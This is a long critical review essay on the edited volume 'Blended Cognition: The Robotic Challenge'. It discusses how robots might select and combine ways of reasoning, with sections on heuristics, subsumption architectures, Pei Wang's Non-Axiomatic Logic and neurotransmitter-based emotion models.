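# Blended Cognition: The Robotic Challenge, edited by Jordi Vallverdú and Vincent C. Müller

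## What is the book, and what does it mean by blended cognition?

*Blended Cognition: The Robotic Challenge* is a collection of eleven essays about how people reason and how robots might. Springer published it in April 2019 as volume 12 of its Series in Cognitive and Neural Systems. Its editors are the philosophers Jordi Vallverdú, of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, and Vincent C. Müller, then at the American College of Thessaloniki. They use "blended cognition" to mean the mixing of many ways of reasoning. They hold that people get through ordinary tasks this way and that robots should be able to do the same.

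The chapters fall into five parts:

- Philosophy: Vallverdú's opening chapter; Lorenzo Magnani on abduction (reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would account for it); Douglas Walton on how an autonomous agent deliberates; Vassilis Galanos on psychoanalysis and cybernetics.
- Engineering: Gabriele Ferretti and Eris Chinellato on emotion in robot vision; Max Talanov and colleagues, Vallverdú among them, on simulating brain chemicals involved in emotion; Maryam Sadat Mirzaei and colleagues on robots and conversation.
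- Psychology: Robert Earl Patterson and Robert G. Eggleston on joining human and machine cognition; Kay-Yut Chen and Daniel S. Levine on numerical choices in economic settings.
- Anthropology: Corentin Chanet and David Eubelen on a model of natural and artificial life built around activity.
- Logics: Pei Wang on a logic of everyday reasoning.

Springer describes Vallverdú and Müller's book as having twelve chapters, but the table of contents lists eleven. The editors present the concept of blended cognition together in a four-page preface, and Vallverdú presents it alone in the nineteen-page first chapter, which shares the book's title. Müller has no chapter of his own.

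### Two camps and a middle way

Vallverdú and Müller start from a dispute over how minds work. On one side they put symbolic AI and statistical methods, because both are formal and work from the top down. Symbolic AI, whose classic form is called "good old-fashioned AI", reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. On the other side is embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the surroundings, and not on the brain or a program alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* gives some of the findings that motivate this view. For instance, gesturing while talking helps people process language as well as communicate, and some visual processing is more closely tied to bodily movement than traditional models predicted.

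This is an odd division, because the advocates of symbols and the advocates of statistics within AI have argued with each other for decades. Grouping them together makes sense only if the lack of a body matters most.

The editors call both camps biased and "theoretically overrated", and propose a "coherent middle way". They argue only briefly against each, saying that a body already has a structure that fixes some of what things can mean to the agent, while purely symbolic systems "are not able to generate meta-discourses". They don't argue for the second claim. If it means that a symbolic program cannot reason about its own reasoning, it is too strong, since programmers have long written rules about which rules to apply.

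A better reason for a middle way is that both camps face the same problem. An agent with many methods of reasoning needs some way to decide which to use, when to switch and how to combine them. This selection problem is the main question the editors put to their contributors. They also give reasons to think that an agent couldn't avoid it by relying on a single method. Data may be missing or wrong, and conditions change. Sometimes a fast answer is worth more than an accurate one. People reason differently when they are sad, excited or part of a crowd, and a group with a supervisor works differently from a swarm without one.

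### The definition

In most of psychology and computer science, a heuristic is a rule or shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer without a full calculation. Vallverdú and Müller use the word more broadly, for almost any method of reasoning. To them, blended cognition means selecting and combining several of these methods, consciously or not, during a task. The methods can run in parallel or in sequence, and a sequence can include changes of direction and dead ends. Some methods work on symbols, as in mental arithmetic, while others are sensorimotor, meaning that perception guides movement directly, as when a hand tightens around something slippery.

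The editors then divide what the agent has to manage into "semantics", "body" and "mind", each used in a special sense. "Semantics" is the value that information has for the agent at a specific moment. "Body" covers what the agent's body needs and what it can do, including its degrees of freedom (the independent ways in which it can move), its flexibility and how well it absorbs impacts. "Mind" is the set of heuristics that produce answers to incoming data. Most importantly, none of these has permanent control over the others, and the same holds for the layers inside each. For example, someone with a burning hand might interrupt a plan or endure the pain to carry it out.

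The editors say that people blend heuristics at the sensorimotor level, but they place heuristics under "mind" and requirements and capacities under "body". This leaves it unclear where a sensorimotor heuristic belongs in the scheme.

A bigger difference is between selecting methods and combining them. A walker who follows a map to the edge of town and then goes by instinct is selecting, because she uses one method at a time. If she uses the map to rule out some streets and instinct to choose among the rest, she is combining the two methods to reach one answer. A robot needs only a switch to select methods, but to combine them it needs a common form for their outputs, which is much harder to build. Vallverdú and Müller write of systems that "use or even partially combine" several methods, so they see the difference, but they don't pursue it.

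### A cup of coffee

The editors' example is a young researcher with a headache who goes to buy a coffee. They class walking, watching the path, feeling pain, and recognising and avoiding objects as automatic, and putting down the hot cup as a decision. The rest of the classification here is an interpretation of their story.

| What happens | Automatic | Decided | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to the machine | Pain, walking, avoiding obstacles | To get a coffee | |
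| She pays | Grasping the coins | Which drink to buy | Touch finds the coins while sight finds the code for coffee with milk |
| She waits, thinking about dinner | Noticing a smell | | The smell, plus what she knows about the machine, tells her that the coffee is ready |
| She carries the cup, which is too hot | Passing it from hand to hand | | |
| A friend phones with a serious problem | Hearing the phone | To put the cup on a stable surface; which files to send | The heat, the risk to her skin, the friend's need and her own unfinished work all affect what she does next |
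| She goes back to the office | Walking | To pick the cup up carefully | |

The phone call best supports the editors' case. A sensation, a forecast of injury and a social obligation all influence a single act, and it is hard to see how a system that only followed rules or only had reflexes would handle it gracefully. Much of the rest is only multitasking. Thinking about the fridge while a machine fills a cup doesn't combine two methods of reasoning, because the two activities are unrelated.

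The story also leaves the selection problem unsolved. She stops swapping hands and looks for a surface at about the right moment, but the example doesn't explain why she does so then. The editors' conclusion that she "has blended several heuristics and strategies" only redescribes her success.

The preface lists twenty-one heuristics as a sample from a much longer list. They include deduction, induction, abduction, analogy, common sense, imitation, fuzzy logics, non-monotonic logics (which let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive), Bayesian and frequentist statistics, moral codes, swarm reactions, and the availability, representativeness and anchoring heuristics from the psychology of error.

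The list mixes different kinds of things. Syllogisms are a form of deduction, so it counts some methods twice. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what a probability is, and an agent can't simply average the two schools (Vallverdú, who wrote a book on their dispute, knows this). A moral code settles what an agent ought to do, not what it ought to believe. A swarm reaction belongs to a group. This mixture is harmless in a casual description of human life, but it is a problem for a robot designer, because a controller that has to choose among methods needs information about each one's inputs, outputs and use of computing resources.

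### Culture, and the case for bias

Vallverdú's opening chapter of *Blended Cognition* (2019) widens the idea from the individual to biology and culture. He treats human cognition as a combination of biological and "(multi)cultural values". He presents the ability to use several heuristics on one task as a better model of people and a guide to creative, adaptive AI. He cites a range of research, including studies of bacteria that follow chemical gradients, honey bees that place zero in order with other numbers, arithmetic across cultures, and moral judgement in a foreign language.

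His open paper of the following year gives a fuller idea of what the cultural half might involve. In *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning*, Vallverdú (2020) contrasts early Greek philosophers, who traced causes back to a single origin, with Buddhist, Hindu, Confucian and Taoist thinkers, who held that the human mind reconstructs causality from constant change. He infers that what counts as a cause depends on the reasoner's standpoint, and that different starting points have led to different and fruitful heuristics. The contrast is very broad, since it assigns one position to four large traditions, but it explains why he would want a theory of reasoning to include cultural variety. If traditions differ in their methods as well as their beliefs, no single tradition's logic can serve as the model of human thought.

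The other theme is bias. According to Springer's blurb, what people once saw as "bad reasoning" is now the key to the "richness, adaptability and creativity" of human cognition. The editors are more cautious in the preface, saying only that adaptability brings some benefits while it produces some biases, so the biases could still be a drawback.

In the 2020 paper, Vallverdú leans towards the blurb's view. He asks whether our biased way of thinking might be the mechanism that makes us creative, and urges deep-learning researchers to look into "the great power of cognitive biases". His main evidence is work by Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa, who built a model of human cognitive biases into machine-learning algorithms and compared them with five standard methods, including neural networks and random forests. Vallverdú reports that models of this kind can learn from small and biased datasets.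 This is a real advantage, but it is limited to particular biases on a particular sort of problem, and it isn't evidence that bias makes us creative. Vallverdú also adds that designers must still control malicious bias and reduce bias in the data. Vallverdú (2026) similarly proposes neurodiversity as a source of ideas for more varied and imaginative AI.

### What the older theories already had

Vallverdú cites Herbert Simon, Gerd Gigerenzer, and Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner in his chapter, but none of them appears in the preface, though all had already worked on parts of this subject.

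Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting a threshold for what is acceptable, looking through the options, and taking the first that reaches it. Vallverdú and Müller say that imperfect reasoning can at least meet minimal requirements, and that agents trade accuracy against speed, so their view is close to Simon's. They differ from him in emphasizing the combination of several methods, since an agent with a single method that takes little computation could still be boundedly rational.

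The adaptive toolbox comes much closer. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, Gigerenzer and Todd describe the mind as drawing on a collection of simple heuristics, each suited to certain environments. One of their examples is a decision tree for heart-attack patients. It classifies a patient as high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 91. Otherwise, it classifies patients under 62.5 years old as low risk, and older patients as high risk only if they have a fast heart rhythm called sinus tachycardia. The tree uses at most three of the 19 measurements a hospital might take, yet it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

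Each heuristic in the toolbox consists of a rule for searching, a rule for stopping the search and a rule for deciding. Gigerenzer and Todd build new heuristics by recombining these rules or by nesting one heuristic inside another, so their theory already includes combination. It also restricts which rules can go together. For example, a heuristic that stops searching at the first cue on which two options differ has to decide on that cue alone, because it has no others. The preface gives no such restrictions for blending, and a designer would need them.

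Gigerenzer and Todd, writing some twenty years earlier, also raise two objections that apply to the editors' long list. First, an agent with a separate heuristic for every slightly different situation would need an unworkable number of them and would not know what to do in a new situation. They therefore propose keeping each heuristic simple enough to work in new situations too. Second, they say psychologists tend to mistake their own laboratory tools for models of the mind. In 1967, for example, Harold Kelley proposed that people work out causes by something like Fisher's analysis of variance. The editors seem to make the same mistake when they include frequentist statistics among the methods that people blend on an ordinary day.

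The defence of "bad reasoning" also has a precedent. Gigerenzer and Todd complained that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research programme had tainted heuristics by tying them to the word "bias". Gigerenzer and Todd judged reasoning by how well it works in the world rather than by whether it obeys the laws of logic and probability. This gives them a test that the blurb lacks, because they can reject a heuristic that does badly in its environment even if it is typically human.

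Conceptual blending is a different idea from blended cognition, despite the similar name. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) describes how people merge two sets of ideas into a third. In 1993 a sailing magazine reported that a catamaran bound from San Francisco to Boston was 4.5 days ahead of the "ghost" of a clipper that had made the passage in 1853. The two voyages are the inputs, and a generic frame (sailing from San Francisco to Boston) connects them. Readers project parts of both into a blend in which the two boats leave on the same day and race. The race exists only in the blend, but readers can still draw true conclusions from it, such as that the catamaran was faster.

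Fauconnier and Turner's blends combine content, whereas Vallverdú and Müller's combine methods. But a conceptual blend contains something its inputs lacked, and that is a useful standard for blended cognition too. If two methods of reasoning could merge into a third that could do things neither could do alone, blended cognition would be a new kind of claim, well beyond the observation that people have many methods and switch between them. The coffee example doesn't show methods merging in this way.

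The editors do widen the range of cognition considered. The toolbox mostly holds rules for judging from cues, and conceptual blending concerns meaning. Neither explains much about someone whose fingers are burning while she thinks about a friend, and a robot with hands needs a theory that covers both the pain and the thought. Researchers on bounded rationality have since begun to address the same gap. *Embodied bounded rationality* (Viale, Gallagher and Gallese, 2023) introduces a collection that connects heuristics to the body. In that collection, Samuel Nordli and Peter Todd, Gigerenzer's co-author on the toolbox, argue that an action-selection mechanism common to all vertebrates underlies both cognition and heuristic decision-making in humans. This mechanism is at least a candidate solution to the selection problem, for which the preface contains only a brief call for a layered control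 system.

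## How would a robot choose among its ways of reasoning?

Vallverdú and Müller discuss the selection problem in one short paragraph on engineering. They call for a subsumption architecture (a robot control design made of layered behaviours), a "layer-managing system" that lets the agent switch between heuristics or combine them, and a division of the possible flows of action into discrete steps. The result would be a grid of procedures, mechanisms, heuristics and codes, which the agent combines at different points according to its needs and skills. They don't explain what each cell of the grid contains, or what information the layer-managing system would use to select among heuristics.

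### Subsumption and the layer manager

The roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture in 1986. Its control system is a stack of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The bottom layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, the next might make it wander, and a third might send it towards places worth exploring. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can override a lower one by replacing its inputs or blocking its outputs. When the higher layer does neither, the lower one carries on, so a robot whose exploring layer breaks down still avoids obstacles.

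This suits the editors in some ways, since reflexes don't have to wait for a planner and no layer is always in charge. But the designer decides in advance which layers can override which, and the wiring doesn't change. Suppose that "let go of hot things" is a low layer and "carry the coffee to the office" a higher one. The plan can suppress the reflex, but not the reverse. The designer could add an exception for very hot cups, and another for when a child is standing underneath, but the exceptions would then determine most of the robot's choices. Such fixed wiring is hard to reconcile with the editors' demand for "no pre-established and rigid hierarchy of control".

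Subsumption is also a poor fit for combining methods. Olson (2025), in *Constructivist Robots Assembling Value-Based Decision Heuristics*, a master's thesis at Delft, lists subsumption among the "arbitration" methods, which pick one action from a set. A separate family of methods, "command fusion", merges the outputs of several behaviours into one motor command. The editors want robots to combine methods as well as choose among them, so they should have asked for both arbitration and command fusion.

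Perhaps the manager is meant to fix both problems by changing the priorities while the robot operates. In that case the manager has the permanent control that the editors say no layer has, and it needs a rule of its own. If it reasons about which rule to use, it needs a way to choose that reasoning too, and so on. Olson describes this regress and the usual way to stop it, which is to give up looking for the best method and let a fixed rule make a good enough guess. Psychologists have proposed several such rules. An agent could learn from rewards which strategies work, weigh the effort each strategy takes against its benefit, or reuse whatever worked in similar situations.

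Olson's robot uses an automated theorem prover to build its strategies from parts. It scores each option on several cues, merges the scores that share a scale, ranks the options and picks the best. It then either accepts the result or repeats the process with new options or cues. Olson tried three of these strategies on a simulated household robot looking for a book. The designer still supplies the cues and a predefined method for deciding how to merge them. Some predefined method seems unavoidable, so the editors' ban on fixed hierarchies can apply to the layers but not to everything above them. The preface gives no selection rule.

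### Handling things and asking questions

Three chapters bear directly on the missing rule. Lorenzo Magnani's chapter is about manipulative abduction, in which a person reaches a hypothesis partly by handling things. The "external semiotic anchors" of his title are objects and signs outside the head, such as diagrams, that a person uses to do some of the thinking. A mechanic does something similar when she presses on one pipe after another until an engine stops rattling. A robot could shake a closed box to find out what is in it. In both cases the action is a step in the reasoning, so a controller that finished reasoning before the robot moved would never form the hypothesis.

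In Magnani's wider theory, abduction depends heavily on context. According to Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú (2021), in *What the #®¥§≠$@ is Creativity?*, logicians had disagreed over whether an abductive hypothesis must explain the puzzling fact, and whether it leaves the reasoner's ignorance in place. Magnani holds that abduction has each of these features only in some circumstances. This eased the disagreement, but it doesn't help a robot decide when to switch from deduction to abduction. The editors describe the link between abduction and blended cognition as a field to explore later.

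Douglas Walton's chapter is about practical reasoning, which ends in an action. Walton, who worked on the theory of argument, had long used a simple scheme for it:

- I have a goal.
- Carrying out this action is a means to the goal.
- Therefore I ought, practically speaking, to carry out the action.

The conclusion stands only until someone asks a critical question that the reasoner can't answer. The table applies Walton's usual questions to a hospital robot that has twenty minutes to take a blood sample to the laboratory and is considering taking the lift. The robot and the methods in the last column are illustrations that don't come from Walton.

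| Critical question | The robot's case | A method that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do I have other goals that might conflict with this one? | Its battery is low, and it mustn't delay patients | The hospital's rules |
| What other actions would achieve the goal? | It could use the ramp | Searching a map |
| Which of them is the most efficient? | The ramp takes nine minutes; the lift takes two, plus the wait | Arithmetic |
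| Can I actually do it? | The lift has sometimes been out of order | Induction from past trips |
| What else would happen if I did? | It might take up space that a patient's bed needs | Predicting what people will do |

Each question narrows the choice of method, because a map search can't reveal whether the lift is broken, and arithmetic can't settle whether a patient matters more than a sample. A programmer could use this as a partial rule for selecting methods. But the scheme lacks a rule for when to stop asking questions. Every answer takes time and can raise further questions, and a robot with twenty minutes can't spend nearly all of them deliberating.

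### One logic in place of many

In the book's last chapter, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, instead proposes a single logic for everyday reasoning, called Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). A designer using it would have far fewer methods to choose among. The AI system NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is built on NAL.

The logic assumes that the reasoner always lacks sufficient knowledge and resources. Wang (2021) explains in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that knowledge is insufficient because problems are often new, so the system has neither an algorithm for them nor the data to learn one. Resources are insufficient because a new problem can arrive at any moment with its own deadline. Any belief may therefore be revised, which is why Wang calls the logic "non-axiomatic".

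A basic statement in NAL, such as "robin → bird", means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. It has two numbers attached. In the simplest case, which Wang set out in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993), the system has checked n examples and found that m of them support the statement. Then:

- frequency: f = m/n
- confidence: c = n/(n + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence measures how well the frequency would stand up to new evidence. As evidence accumulates, confidence approaches 1 without reaching it, at a rate set by the constant k. Wang used k = 2 in 1993, but the figures in the 2021 paper fit k = 1, so the calculations below use 1. A lift that worked on its only trip has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. A lift that worked on all of a hundred trips has the same frequency but a confidence of 0.99.

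Each of Wang's rules of inference takes two statements that share a term. In the examples below, from the 2021 paper, every premise has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A robin is a bird; a bird is an animal | A robin is an animal | 0.81 |
| Induction | Tweety is a robin; Tweety is yellow | Robins are yellow | 0.45 |
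| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow; Tweety is yellow | Tweety is a goldfinch | 0.45 |

For deduction from purely positive premises, the system multiplies the two confidences, giving 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An inductive or abductive step counts as at most one observation. Here it counts as 0.81 of one, so the confidence is 0.81/(0.81 + 1), or 0.45. The confidence from a single such step can't exceed 0.5, however good the premises are. The conclusion about robins is silly, but the system gives it low confidence and will soon encounter robins that aren't yellow. The abductive step likewise ignores the fact that Tweety can't be both a robin and a goldfinch, and the conflict is left for later inference to detect.

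### Pooling the evidence

When two bodies of evidence bear on the same statement, the system combines them using the revision rule. Suppose the hospital robot has found the lift working on 8 of 10 trips, which gives a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. A second robot reports that the lift worked on only 1 of its 5 trips, which gives a frequency of 0.2 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. Together they have 9 successes in 15 trips, so the pooled frequency is 0.6 and the confidence is 15/16, or 0.94. The pooled frequency is higher than the plain average of 0.5 because the first robot made more trips, so its evidence counts for more. The confidence rises even though the two robots disagree, because it depends only on the amount of evidence.

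The same calculation works when the evidence comes from inference. In Wang's example, the system has deduced that Tweety is an animal, with frequency 1.0 and confidence 0.73. It then receives a judgment from another source that Tweety isn't one, with frequency 0.0 and confidence 0.9. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of evidence behind each judgment, n = kc/(1 − c). With k = 1, that is about 2.7 observations for and 9 against. The pooled frequency is 2.7/11.7, or 0.23, and the confidence is 11.7/12.7, or 0.92. (Both results are the same for any value of k.) The system then revises the beliefs behind the deduction. Even "a bird is an animal", which it received as a fact, drops from a frequency of 1.0 to 0.93.

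Researchers have proposed other rules for combining evidence, though adding it sounds like common sense. In *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1994), Wang argues that a well-known rival theory of evidence needs a new combination rule, the one that NARS uses. The revision rule also requires that the two bodies of evidence don't overlap, which matters a good deal in practice. If the robots shared some of their lift rides, adding their totals would count those rides twice.

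To act, a robot has to turn the two numbers into a decision. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) presents a programming language for NARS agents and gives the formula that one current version uses to calculate an "expectation", e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. The system acts when e passes a threshold that the programmer sets. The hospital robot's own experience of the lift gives an expectation of 0.77, but the second robot's report lowers it to 0.59. With a threshold of 0.7, the hospital robot would now take the ramp.

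Brady also shows an agent learning what to do. Twice, the agent observes that it sees food, a grab follows, and it has food. Given the goal of having food, it grabs when it next sees some, although nobody has programmed that rule. Longer plans are less dependable. Brady warns that success depends on the number of reasoning cycles allowed, the priorities and the threshold.

### Does one logic support blending or compete with it?

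NAL largely removes the choice between deduction, induction and abduction, because the position of the shared term in the premises determines which rule applies. If both premises are about Tweety, the system can use induction. The system still has to choose its premises, and NARS does this by priority. It keeps many tasks open, gives each a priority that changes with experience and context, and takes one small step on one task at a time. Tasks and beliefs with higher priority are more likely to be selected. NARS may therefore treat the same question differently the second time it is asked, and even give a different answer.

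This is close to the flexible behaviour the editors describe, and no type of inference permanently controls the others. NAL also gives every conclusion a frequency and a confidence, whichever rule produced it, which provides the common form needed to combine methods.

As an account of the machinery, though, NAL is a rival to blended cognition. Wang distinguishes three ways of putting reasoning and learning in one machine. A hybrid system joins existing techniques, an integrated system has separate modules that its designers planned together, and a unified system uses one technique for both. The editors' grid of heuristics is hybrid, or at best integrated. Wang accepts that hybrids do well in special applications, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson, where engineers can fit the parts together for the task. Hybrids have trouble when their parts have to cooperate in situations nobody anticipated,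 which are the situations the editors want blending for.

The two approaches also explain human reasoning differently. Vallverdú and Müller list the representativeness heuristic, judging by resemblance, as one method among many. In the Linda problem, a standard demonstration of this heuristic, people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition* uses one logic to reinterpret this result and several others. If this works, some of the twenty-one heuristics in the preface are names for what a single process does in different circumstances, and a robot wouldn't need a module for each.

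Relying on a single logic has limits too. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares NAL with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a rival that Goertzel helped to develop. PLN also uses the probability of each term, such as how common birds are in the relevant setting. When these probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often give nearly the same product of frequency and confidence. When the probabilities are well known, PLN's induction and abduction become strongly Bayesian and the similarity disappears. A hospital robot with reliable statistics on how often lifts fail would benefit from using them. NAL can take them in as further evidence but gives them no special role.

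The body is a bigger gap. In the notes to *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang says that being embodied means taking experience into account, and uses this definition to argue about whether a laptop has a body. The definition leaves out most of what the editors mean by "body". NARS can send commands to motors and receive feedback, but a hand losing its grip on a cup has to react within a fraction of a second, and a dedicated controller would probably handle that better than a chain of inferences.

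Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, keeps to one core technique but allows others as "plug-in tools" for specific tasks. Wang's teams have combined NARS with other techniques in projects for Cisco and in a system that warns drivers of collisions. For a robot, blending other methods around one core logic seems to me a more workable design than the editors' grid. In a 2025 paper, Wang and Kristinn Thórisson call their approach "middle-out" and present NARS as neither symbolic nor subsymbolic, which recalls the editors' middle way. The second edition of Wang's *Non-axiomatic Logic* (2025) turns the formal theory into a textbook.

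The priorities remain the weak point, since the choice among ways of reasoning now depends entirely on them. The 2021 paper leaves out how NARS calculates them because the details are too complicated for its example. In 2025, Wang still named the control mechanism as a focus of current development.

### Constraints and triggers

Vallverdú returned to the selection problem in the 2021 paper on creativity that he wrote with Alger Sans Pinillos, a philosopher at the University of Pavia. They say that how people choose among methods is a fundamental question, and they answer it with constraints, triggers and abduction. (The English version mistakenly credits blended cognition to Mason Currey, who wrote a book on artists' routines. The Catalan original, *Què #®¥§≠$@ és la creativitat?*, credits it to "one of us".)

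Constraints are whatever limits the options a person considers, including genes, brain chemistry, language and upbringing. A trigger is something that changes those limits. In Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú's main example, from a *Star Wars* film, Obi-Wan can't find a planet in the Jedi archives, although gravity shows that it should be there. He never considers that someone erased the record, because only a Jedi could have done it and he assumes that no Jedi would. A child in Yoda's class, who doesn't share the assumption, suggests this explanation at once, and the remark acts as the trigger. Abduction then involves generating hypotheses ("fill-up") and choosing among them ("cutdown").

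A programmer could implement some of this as a program that stores its constraints as a list of assumptions and looks for hypotheses that fit them. If none explained the observation, the program would drop an assumption and search again. But Obi-Wan has thousands of assumptions, including that his friend is honest and that the map reader works. The paper gives no rule for which to drop first, and without one most of the program's searches would be useless.

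The authors say that their account, like other theories of abduction, "cannot give a clear answer" on either fill-up or cutdown, and they turn to the community, where people generate and choose options together. They also deny that anyone can formalise creativity. If they are right, their answer to the selection problem can describe a choice after someone has made it but can't help a robot make one.

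Their other example shows how important cutdown is. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. Sans Pinillos and Vallverdú attribute the plausibility of his hypothesis to his calculations and a belief in a harmonious cosmos. They don't mention that he later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Le Verrier had the same constraints and the same kind of trigger both times, so a robot that copied his method would have needed something more to tell the good guess from the bad one.

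## How do the engineering chapters give robots emotion, vision and conversation?

Emotion could help a robot choose among its ways of reasoning by giving it priorities. Fear, for example, makes a pedestrian jump out of the road without first comparing methods. Two of the book's three engineering chapters try to give robots something similar, one through simulated brain chemistry and the other through vision. The third is about conversation, in which people have to work out each other's feelings as well as their words.

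### Eight emotions from three chemicals

Max Talanov and colleagues model emotion through monoamine neurotransmitters, a group of brain chemicals that includes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. They build on a theory that Hugo Lövheim, a co-author of the chapter, published in 2012. Lövheim treats the levels of these three chemicals as the axes of a cube. Each corner represents a different combination of low and high levels, and he assigns it one of the eight basic emotions listed by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins.

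| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Low | Low | Low |
| Distress | Low | Low | High |
| Fear | Low | High | Low |
| Anger | Low | High | High |
| Disgust | High | Low | Low |
| Surprise | High | Low | High |
| Joy | High | High | Low |
| Interest | High | High | High |

Researchers disagree about these pairings. *Monoamine Neurotransmitters Control Basic Emotions and Affect Major Depressive Disorders* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2022) links dopamine to joy, serotonin to disgust, and noradrenaline to both fear and anger. In Lövheim's cube, noradrenaline is low in fear, so an engineer who wants to copy the chemistry of fear has to choose a theory first.

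### What fear does to the computer

In *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems*, Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues (2016) apply the cube to an ordinary computer. Their architecture, NEUCOGAR, assigns the three chemicals to five properties of the machine. They want the emotional structure to be the cognitive structure, as they believe it is in people, rather than a module attached to a reasoning system. The last column of the table shows their scheme applied to fear.

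| Property of the computer | What raises it | In fear |
|---|---|---|
| How busy the processors are on average | Dopamine, serotonin | Raised by dopamine alone |
| How unevenly the work falls on the processors | Noradrenaline | Low |
| How unevenly memory is shared out | Noradrenaline | Low |
| How much data the system stores | Dopamine, serotonin | Raised by dopamine alone |
| How many connections link its parts | Serotonin | Low |

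So a frightened computer works hard and remembers a lot, which makes sense. But it also spreads its effort evenly, because fear doesn't raise noradrenaline, which in this scheme concentrates computing power on the current activity. A robot with a car coming towards it should concentrate on the car, and it would if the designer used Jiang and colleagues' pairing, in which fear raises noradrenaline.

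Vallverdú and colleagues tested only the dopamine axis. They used NEST, a program that simulates networks of spiking neurons, to model a brain circuit involved in movement. In the circuit's direct pathway, the cortex excites the striatum, which inhibits cells that normally hold back the thalamus. The thalamus can then excite the cortex more strongly. An indirect pathway has the opposite effect, and dopamine favours the direct one.

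The researchers released dopamine 400 milliseconds into the one-second simulation, and spiking rose in the thalamus and motor cortex until about 550 milliseconds. They interpret the extra spiking as a rise in computing power and a change in storage, and conclude that the simulation "demonstrated the soundness" of the approach on this axis.

The researchers call the simulated state fear, but their model contained no threat and nothing to decide. Dopamine is also high in anger, joy and interest, so they could have called the same run joy. They acknowledge part of this problem, saying they need serotonin to distinguish joy, fear, disgust and humiliation, and noradrenaline to distinguish all eight emotions.

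The book chapter adds the other two chemicals, as does a companion paper by Leukhin, Talanov and colleagues, *Bio-plausible simulation of three monoamine systems to replicate emotional phenomena*, which models all three systems in a rat's brain. Dopamine and noradrenaline increased the computing resources the simulation used, while serotonin decreased them. The serotonin result contradicts the 2016 scheme, in which serotonin makes the processors busier, but the chapter still presents the results as a sign that the approach is broadly correct.

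The researchers report the resources needed to calculate the emotional state itself, and a simulation with more spikes takes more work. These figures therefore don't support Vallverdú's inference, in a summary for the public, UABDivulga's *Scared computers* (2019), that robots could use such mechanisms to manage their resources efficiently. A weather program may need more computing time for a storm than for a calm day, but the extra time doesn't help the computer do anything else.

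Vallverdú and Müller describe the chapter's model as "very close to physical implementation via memristors", but the reported results come from software. Memristors are electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

### Would the robot feel fear, or decide better?

Copying the chemistry of an emotion might produce neither a feeling nor a better decision. The objection that it might not produce a feeling applies to any computational account of the mind. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* argues that computations are abstract relations, since the same one can run on many kinds of hardware, but an experience is a quality that someone has. Even if an experience is a computation, we can still ask why the computation feels like anything, whereas nothing about temperature is left to explain once we know that it is the motion of particles.

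Vallverdú and colleagues partly concede this. They say a computer might be able to simulate higher functions such as consciousness on top of the basic chemistry, but call this "an unproven hypothesis". In the related paper *Emotional simulations and depression diagnostics* (2016), Vallverdu Segura, Talanov and colleagues refer to a "fear-like" state, which is a better name for what they simulate.

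The objection about decisions matters more to a robot designer, since a robot could use fear to act sensibly without feeling it. The authors reply that emotions regulate thought, including the choice of strategy. They imagine a system that reasons by deduction, induction and abduction, with artificial neurotransmitters influencing each kind of reasoning. This is very close to blended cognition, but they claim only that NEUCOGAR lets researchers start thinking about how an agent switches between strategies. *Neuropunk Revolution. Hacking Cognitive Systems towards Cyborgs 3.0* (2022) returns to the architecture and again asserts that emotion matters in decision making.

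Scarinzi and Cañamero (2022) make the same general case without appealing to chemistry. In *Toward Affective Interactions*, they describe emotions in robots as "second-order" controls, which change the robot's priorities so that it adapts quickly and selects better actions.

Game researchers have used Lövheim's cube in roughly this way. In their prototype, a character's hunger, tiredness, need for company and safety change its levels of the three chemicals. These levels produce an emotion, which influences the character's next behaviour. The characters acted much as psychologists would expect, although that is a weak test because the designers decide what each emotion does.

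This arrangement gives the designer fewer links to set. Suppose a robot has ten needs and twenty behaviours. If every need affects every behaviour directly, the designer has to set 10 × 20 = 200 links. If the needs act only through three chemicals, there are 10 × 3 links into the chemicals and 3 × 20 out of them, or 90 in all. The drawback is that the robot can't distinguish two situations that produce the same chemical levels, so it might respond to a low battery as it would to a falling shelf.

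### Seeing that a knife is dangerous

Gabriele Ferretti and Eris Chinellato ask whether the kind of vision that guides a grasp can carry emotional value, so that a robot would reach differently for a sponge than for a broken glass.

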